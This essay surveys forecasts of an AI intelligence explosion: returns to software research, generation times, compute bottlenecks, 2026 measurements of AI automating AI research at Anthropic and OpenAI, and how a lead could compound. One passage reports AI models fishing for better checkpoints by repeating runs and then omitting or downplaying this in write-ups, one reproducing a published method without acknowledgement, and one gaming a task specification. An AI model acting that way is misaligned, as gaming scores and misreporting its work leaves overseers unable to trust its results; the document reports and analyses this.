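Suppose that the software's efficiency, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A^1.1 a year. Ten doublings would make the software 1,024 times as efficient. By calculus, they would take (1 − 1,024^−0.1) ÷ 0.1 years. Since 1,024^0.1 is 2, that is (1 − ½) ÷ 0.1, or 5 years. With an exponent of 0.9, they would take (2 − 1) ÷ 0.1, or 10 years.

Only the process with the exponent of 1.1 is explosive in the mathematical sense. It becomes infinite after ten years, when the other reaches 1,024 times its starting level. Its tenth doubling takes about four months, compared with sixteen for the other. But the two look similar at first. After one year the software is 2.9 times as efficient in one case and 2.6 times in the other, and nobody can measure AI progress accurately enough to be sure of that difference.

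The starting speed can easily matter more than the exponent. If the process with an exponent of 0.9 starts three times as fast, it finishes its ten doublings in three years and four months, well ahead of the "explosive" one. Eth and Davidson give a similar example with r at 0.7. If the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts one month, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but the software still becomes about 30 times as capable in less than a year. They think this roughly matches the pace of the most advanced AI today, which also benefits from companies buying more and better chips. So a fading process could still bring one more year of very fast progress, starting from AI that can already do its makers' jobs.

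### Estimates of the returns ratio

Ege Erdil, the sceptic about short timelines whom Patel interviewed, made some of the main historical estimates in 2024 with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, for the research group Epoch AI. Their best data came from image recognition. They measured how quickly the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard had fallen, and estimated research effort from the number of people publishing on the subject. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

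Most of these fields have little to do with modern AI. The chess programs, for example, did not use neural networks, and the figure for reinforcement learning measures how much data a system needs rather than how much computing power. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, since the average author in a booming field may become less skilled or experienced.

A more serious problem, which worries GovAI's researchers, is that computing power was growing throughout the period. A software explosion would have to do without the larger experiments that this growth allowed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, found that research labour could easily replace computing power in one of its models but hardly at all in the other. Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 if hardware keeps growing, and between 0.5 and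 2 if it doesn't. They put the probability of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) make their forecast by starting with the historical figure of 1.4 from image recognition and adjusting it five times.

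| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Some of the easy improvements will be gone before AI takes over | 1.2 |

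Each adjustment is reasonable, but the sizes are mostly guesses. For example, the doubling in the top row is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. The final estimate would be about 0.6 without the doubling, 0.8 without the adjustment for improvements after training, and 2.1 without the one for larger computers. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 per cent chance that r is above 1. The evidence doesn't seem to justify more confidence in either direction.

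*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest estimate of r, which is about 1, the threshold value. The estimate uses a 2024 figure that the efficiency of AI software triples every year, and the leading companies' staff and the world's stock of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year.

They then ask whether AI already helps its own development enough to sustain an acceleration. People still do much of the research, so better software doesn't yet increase research effort in proportion. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that puts models on a single scale. Software that is 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. With r at 1, progress would accelerate on its own only if each extra point increased the effective amount of research by at least 15 per cent.

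The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be strengthening.

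This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. They mention another estimate, from 2026, that software efficiency rises tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent a point, so a loop strength of 9 per cent would be enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, the loop strength would be only about 4 per cent a point, too low on either estimate. Their best suggestion is probably that AI companies should publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, because outsiders have almost no data on the last of these.

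### From a ratio to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden used their range for r in a simulation of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that AI would make at least three years of progress, at the recent rate, within one year. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, to ChatGPT. They put the chance of ten years of progress in one year at about 20 per cent.

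Their estimates for a shorter period, four months, are more relevant to an intelligence explosion. They put the chance of three years of progress in that time at about 40 per cent, and of ten years at about 10 per cent.

These probabilities are all for a scenario in which 30 AIs have replaced each human researcher. Each AI is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour increases 900-fold. The companies get no more computing power after that point, which is a conservative assumption. They never pause to check that a new system is safe or legal, or to let people understand what the AI has done.

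The 900-fold increase would not make progress 900 times as fast, because researchers get in each other's way and have to share the computers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software would improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it has recently, with a median of 8. At the median, a doubling that now takes three months would take about 11 days. Part of the evidence comes from interviews with five AI researchers. Their answers about the overall effect implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast, but their answers about each separate source of the speed-up implied 28 times.

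This initial jump matters more to the results than r does. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, λ is effectively 0.3 and β is 0.25, so at first each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last. They also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. In the typical simulation, AI progress suddenly becomes much faster, speeds up slightly for a while and then slows down.

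The GovAI calculation instead starts from today's pace, without a jump, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Its ratio of 1.39 isn't far from 1.2, but the difference between λ and β is 0.39 instead of 0.05. If Davidson and Houlden are right about λ and β, acceleration alone would take much longer than GovAI's 17 months to reach ten times today's pace. If they are also right about the jump, progress might get close to that pace on the first day.

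In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, AI's speed-up of research arrives all at once, which could exaggerate the explosion. An AI that speeds up research 30-fold would probably come after one that sped it up tenfold and had already found many of the easier improvements. When they had the speed-up build gradually over five years instead, their main conclusions stayed the same.

All the forecasts so far hold hardware fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let it vary in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, progress in one area of research helps the others, and a richer economy pays for more research of every kind. These extra feedback loops can produce an explosion even if the software loop is too weak to do so.

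For example, suppose that making either software or chips 1 per cent better raises its own rate of improvement by 0.7 per cent and the other's by 0.5 per cent. If only one of them improved, its progress would slow down. But when both become 1 per cent better, both improve 1.2 per cent faster, so their progress accelerates.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. With bottlenecks, this result holds only if tasks are automated fast enough. The simulation also assumes complete automation of software research, so it does not predict that growth will explode within six years. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops that run through the economy to be slower than the software loop, because they require earning money and building factories. An r below 1 would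 therefore make an explosion slower and less likely, but still possible.

### The time each round takes

Growth that becomes infinite by a finite date is called singular growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects it, but he examined what would produce it. He argues that the economic models make it look too easy to reach because they treat AI progress as smooth.

A real feedback loop moves in steps, whereas in a smooth model each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the howl gets louder once every tenth of a second. People don't notice such short steps, but an AI company may need months to turn a better training method into a better model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another model from 2026, also includes this delay between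 an improvement in AI and the faster research that results.

Improvement in steps can lead to a completely different result from smooth improvement. Suppose that A starts at 2 and improves at a rate of A² a year. If the improvement is smooth, A becomes infinite after six months. If the whole year's improvement arrives at once, when the company finishes a new model, A rises to 6 after one year, then to 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million in the following three years. A still grows extraordinarily fast, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of models can appear before any given date.

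So singular growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. The standard example, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, is the series of 2, 1 and ½ years that Chalmers quotes from Yudkowsky. Each step in this series doubles computing speed, and the growth becomes infinite only because the time between doublings keeps halving.

For growth to be singular, the generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so growth is not singular. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many generations fit into about a century. But the first million generations take about 14 years in the first case and 13½ in the second, so again, whether growth is singular makes almost no difference to anything people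 would experience.

Training time is the most obvious reason the generation time might not shrink much. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. If the first training run after full automation took two months and each later run took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75 per cent as long, they would fit into eight months. Davidson and Houlden added a similar trade-off to their simulation and found that it hardly changed the results.

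These calculations assume that training can keep getting shorter. Ord thinks it much more likely that the generation time has a minimum. Some improvement loops are already very short. An AI agent can take only seconds to rewrite the program that gives it instructions and tools, but it can't keep improving that program for long if the underlying model stays the same. A better way to train models takes months to develop and use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

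A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not an intelligence explosion. If the minimum were one week and AI software doubled with each generation, it would still double 52 times in a year unless something else stopped it. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year and bring many of the same dangers.

His result also limits what anyone can learn from measuring r. Suppose an AI's abilities grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. This pattern could continue forever without growth becoming infinite, although in many economic models it would mark the beginning of singular growth. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the process, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. An r above 1 is evidence that progress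 will accelerate for now, but r may change later. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to observe than r.

### Where growth levels off

Ord divides a plausible intelligence explosion into four phases. AI begins by improving exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and its progress levels off.

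The growth rate increases only while AI is taking over. It is constant in the next phase, but most of the improvement might happen then.

The limit may be the best possible way to think with a given amount of computing power. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system very far ahead. Progress could also stop much earlier because neural networks are a poor design compared with one nobody has invented, the training data lack information that nobody has written down, or the first system in the series was not good enough to get past some obstacle. Ord therefore warns against assuming that every explosion would end at the same level, or that the result would be close to a perfect mind.

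Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far away the limit is. They suppose that training the first AI able to take over AI research requires about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs by the age of 30. Software would then have to improve about 10,000-fold to become as efficient as the brain, though they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They also argue that the brain is far from ideal, because it has very little experience to learn from compared with its number of connections, people spend only a small part of their lives studying their profession, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch. Combining such factors, they guess that software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before reaching the limit.

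This is the weakest part of their forecast, as they acknowledge. The largest historical improvement they found was a hundredfold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. Even the low end of their range is 10,000 times larger than that. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that progress must stop just above the human level, since the brain is a working example of much more efficient learning. But it gives little evidence about whether AI researchers could find the improvements with the computers they had.

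Progress could also fade long before any such limit because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, and little further gain is possible until AI can improve the other. The initial spurt would be easy to mistake for the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where testing takes many more.

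### Efficiency and intelligence

In these models, A usually measures how much computation a task requires, and therefore how many AI researchers a company can run. It does not represent intelligence in any of them. Ord points out that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", in which the researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards this as a rough lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so if it helped more. But he admits that there is still no actual model of an intelligence explosion.

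Davidson and Houlden try to include intelligence by converting it into an equivalent number of copies. If a cleverer model speeds up research as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. This is enough to calculate the speed of AI research, but it doesn't show what the new AI can do that the old one couldn't.

To get from one to the other, they use a rough estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. On his figures, six years of progress might turn 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people into 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would be about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a median one. These AIs would clearly be superintelligent at AI research, but the factor of three is a guess about a quantity nobody knows how to measure.

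Some popular measures could even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. As an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 90 per cent to 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the AI gets every task right, that number becomes infinite, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at that set of tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a task AI can complete. Ord thinks this measure could become infinite in the same way. An AI with an infinite time horizon might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

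Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities alone could feed back into AI research and accelerate software efficiency, while AI improved much more slowly at work that no computer can check. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything, although a narrow system might discover a better way to learn and so improve more broadly. An r above 1 therefore does not by itself imply that AI would become superintelligent.

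## What AI has achieved in AI research, and whether computing power limits it

Most forecasts based on r start on the day when AI does all of the research at an AI company. That had not happened by December 2026, but AI was doing a growing share of the work, and the companies and outside researchers had begun to measure how much it did and how well. Their results test the first two steps of the argument, automation and explosion.

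### How much of the work AI does

The share of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude leads rose from about 1 per cent in March 2026 to a reported 26 per cent in August. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. Claude's share is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

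Somebody still has to decide that a task is worth doing and write the prompt. Claude's 26 per cent share is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude finished its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would take 74 per cent of the old time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps people with the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces.

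The best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a rumour that misreported this figure as the share of the company's engineers who had "moved to agents". The share of code written by AI can also rise without research going any faster, because when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a tool they use once.

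Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. This is another reason to doubt the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cunningham and colleagues already thought too high.

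John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that people had for years used one generation of AI models to write code for the next. In 2026, the tasks given to models grew larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes Sol carrying out Luna's post-training from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a raw predictor of text into a useful assistant. Because Luna was smaller than Sol, Sol was not building its own successor, but a few years earlier this work would have required a team of engineers.

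### Tests of whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI can take a research project from an idea to a result, which none of these figures shows. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. It gave each model 3,000 hours of time on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that AI runs on. It compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper or had access to the internet.

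On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the methods were compared after similar training times. Sol also seems to have copied older methods rather than invented one. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. A person would have to check everything such an AI researcher reported, which would take up much of the time the AI saves.

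The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

This is a single test against a single paper, and it is a harsh one because Epoch picked a human idea that had worked, while most don't. A fairer test would give human researchers the same chips and no idea to start from, and many of them would probably fail too. Owen and Bye also say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. The result is good evidence that AI could not yet replace AI researchers in the autumn of 2026, but we can't infer much from it about how long that will last.

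Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They gave AI agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on, so the agents could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A repeat with a different model and different supporting software failed in the same ways. The work came from CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project, whose members wrote down their predictions before the runs, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Two questions are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on a paper whose approach differs from their own. The result is still informative because the agents failed after the engineering had gone well.

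AI does much better when its results can be scored. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to reduce the time one chip takes to train a small neural network to recognise 94 per cent of the pictures in a standard set. Fable 5 beat the best existing solution. It also gamed the specification, exploiting the wording of the task instead of doing what the testers meant. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude found fixes for ten measurable faults in other models.

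### Judging ideas

Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can do this by having them choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, a model choosing at random would score between 40 and 60 per cent about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from guessing. Wang (2026) reran the test in November with newer models, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. These models were much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, so improving at those does not seem to automatically make a model better at judging research ideas.

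Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. But choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing the project, because someone has already set the goal and the consequences appear sooner.

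The difference probably comes from how models learn. If a computer can check an answer, a company can train a model on millions of attempts, and the finished model can make a thousand more attempts at a new problem and keep the best. Nobody can do this with research judgement, because it may take months to learn whether a project was worth starting, and the answer often depends on what other people do with the results. One would also expect a system that has learnt to raise scores to fish for checkpoints, which raised the score without improving the method.

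AI research suits this kind of skill unusually well, because a computer can check whether a new method trains a model faster or makes better predictions. A company might therefore automate most of the work without much judgement, by testing enormous numbers of mediocre ideas and keeping the few that succeed. That would satisfy the automation step, but it would require a great many experiments and therefore a lot of computing power.

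### Whether AI is already speeding up progress

From August to October 2026, METR had staff inside Anthropic for 11 weeks to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

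The estimate rests mostly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which puts models on a single scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

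METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and METR's guess is right, each year now brings two years of progress at the old rate. One of those years would have happened anyway, about 0.8 comes from AI's help, and 0.2 comes from other causes. That is a large effect, but an intelligence explosion would have to fit years of progress into months. A doubling also doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough on its own to keep progress accelerating.

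Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic's public statement had also been more reassuring than its private one. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

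### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data show a sharper change. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options, so a perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is equal to that of a coin toss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. Lower values mean better predictions.

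GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models that OpenAI listed. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

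By this one measure, years of progress happened in months in 2026. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

The data do not show what caused the acceleration. AI or people may have found better training methods, and OpenAI may have spent more of its computing power on pretraining. The older trend was also less steady than the straight line fitted to it. GPT-4 came out about four months after GPT-3.5 and scored 0.08 lower, a fall that would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate. Progress after GPT-4 must have been very slow for the average rate to be so low. Perhaps OpenAI focused on other work in those years and has now returned to pretraining, in which case part of the acceleration is catching up. METR's guess of 80 per cent is about Anthropic, so it does not apply to OpenAI's curve.

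A sevenfold change in loss also doesn't mean that AI as a whole improves seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much this matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did among the best downloadable models overall. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov notes that it is unknown whether the same holds inside OpenAI.

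Evidence of this kind has led forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November 2026, reports that all its contributors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the contributor who expected it soonest had given only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The new forecast also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

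Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That seems weak support for such a large change, since METR's own figures for Anthropic range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, depending on the analysis. The forecast also needs AI to get much better at judging research within about a year, and the TASTE results show no sign of that so far. However, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, so a lot could change in a year. The forecast is better read as a sign that informed people now take 2027 seriously than as a measurement.

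### A million researchers in a queue

Suppose that a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week, and that its staff already propose more than that. The laboratory then adds a million AI researchers. They can plan the experiments more carefully and read the results more closely, but the chips still run only 100 a week, and most of the new ideas wait in a queue. (The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which could make the queue longer.)

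How much a shortage of computing power limits progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A taxi company needs a driver for every car, so extra drivers without cars are useless, and σ is zero. A farm can bring in its harvest with many workers and few machines or the other way round, so σ is higher. σ is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of one input to another when the other becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to the first. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive compared with chips, and a laboratory responds by using 2 per cent more chips per researcher, σ is 2.

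Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula to turn the two inputs into an amount of research effort. If they matter equally at the start, it is:

research effort = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is computing power and L is research labour. In this example, both start at 1, and then L rises to a million while K stays at 1.

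| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Research effort afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 |
| 0.9 | about 88 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 250,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, a million times as many researchers get less than twice as much done with the same computing power. If it is 2, they get a quarter of a million times as much done, and the shortage of chips hardly matters.

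When σ is above 1, progress in the model accelerates if r is above 1. When σ is exactly 1 and the inputs matter equally, r has to be above 2. When σ is below 1, no amount of labour can raise research effort above a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

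Whether σ is below 1 matters less for a short explosion than for one that lasts forever. With σ at 0.9, research effort could rise to at most 512 times its original level. Progress would eventually slow down, but a laboratory could do an enormous amount of research first. σ would have to be well below 1 to rule out a dangerous burst.

### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The price of computation fell steeply in those years compared with researchers' pay. If the companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that suggests one can replace the other. Their estimate, based on 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, was 2.58, and if that is right, computing power would not hold back an intelligence explosion.

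Their other model counts experiments instead of computing power. As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the next one, so the model divides the computing power available for research by the amount needed to train a leading system. A laboratory with ten times the chips and models ten times as large can run no more of these experiments than before. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers could not make up for a lack of computing power.

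The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same at every company in every year. Without any variation in that number, it is hard to learn how researchers substitute for large experiments, and Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be badly wrong.

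The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of computing. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar to the original, but 0.89 is below the dividing line of 1. The staff numbers also include everyone at the companies, not just researchers. And all of the data come from years when computing power per employee was rising. In an explosion, a rapidly growing number of AI systems doing research would share a fixed stock of chips, and a σ estimated from those years may not hold under these conditions.

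The paper does not settle whether limited computing power would stop an intelligence explosion. According to the paper, the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments on models close in size to the largest ones.

### Ways round the shortage

Laboratories can stretch limited computing power by running small experiments and extrapolating from them. If a method that works on a model a thousandth of the full size also works at full size, a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power it would need for one. Researchers already do this to some extent. But a constant reduction in experiment size doesn't change whether an explosion happens in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because it increases the number of experiments only once, and then computing power limits the laboratory again. The bottleneck goes away only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating,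 so that ever smaller experiments are enough.

If more efficient software halves the computing power each training run needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the second model, the company gains no extra experiments this way, because it also uses the better software to train a more capable system, and its experiments have to grow to match. A company that cared more about research than about its next product could hold the size of its experiments fixed for a while and run more of them. It could also move chips from serving customers to research, though only once.

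Researchers can make up for a shortage of chips mainly by choosing better experiments. A laboratory that can run 100 tests a week does far better if it can tell in advance which ones will fail. AI seems to lack this skill. In Epoch's test, the two models used part of a limited supply of computing time to repeat runs that could teach them nothing. A million researchers with judgement like that would make the queue for computing time longer. But if AI's judgement reached the level of the best human researchers, the shortage of chips would also matter much less, so poor judgement and scarce chips could both become weaker obstacles at about the same time.

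Evidence from 2026 counts somewhat against the idea that computing power tightly limits AI research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the following year. But the companies kept adding chips, so this doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips stayed fixed.

### Measurements that would help

A company could estimate σ much better than outsiders can. It could randomly give some research teams twice the computing power, others twice as many AI agents, and others both, then compare their progress after a few months. If the extra agents helped only the teams that also had extra computing power, σ would be low. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials themselves.

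The spending figures that GovAI and Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish would help too, because they would replace the assumed ratio of a third with an actual one. If OpenAI added the size of each training run to its record of losses, outsiders could separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger runs. It would also help to know how often a method that works on a small model fails on a large one, because the whole argument about small experiments depends on that.

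The most informative test of automation would repeat Epoch's test with new papers each time and give human teams the same budget. Tests of judgement could use proposals that someone later carried out, so that the results would determine the right answer rather than experts' opinions.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence is too poor to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that the public depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release. It adds that even with better data, an extreme intelligence explosion might be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Some of the missing data are in the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted.

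## Whether a fast explosion would make an AI dominant

Suppose one developer automates its AI research six months before its nearest rival and then progresses ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at its old pace. In general, the gap at that point is the length of the lead multiplied by the speed-up.

| Lead | Progress made if twice as fast | If 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast |
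| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | almost 2 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |

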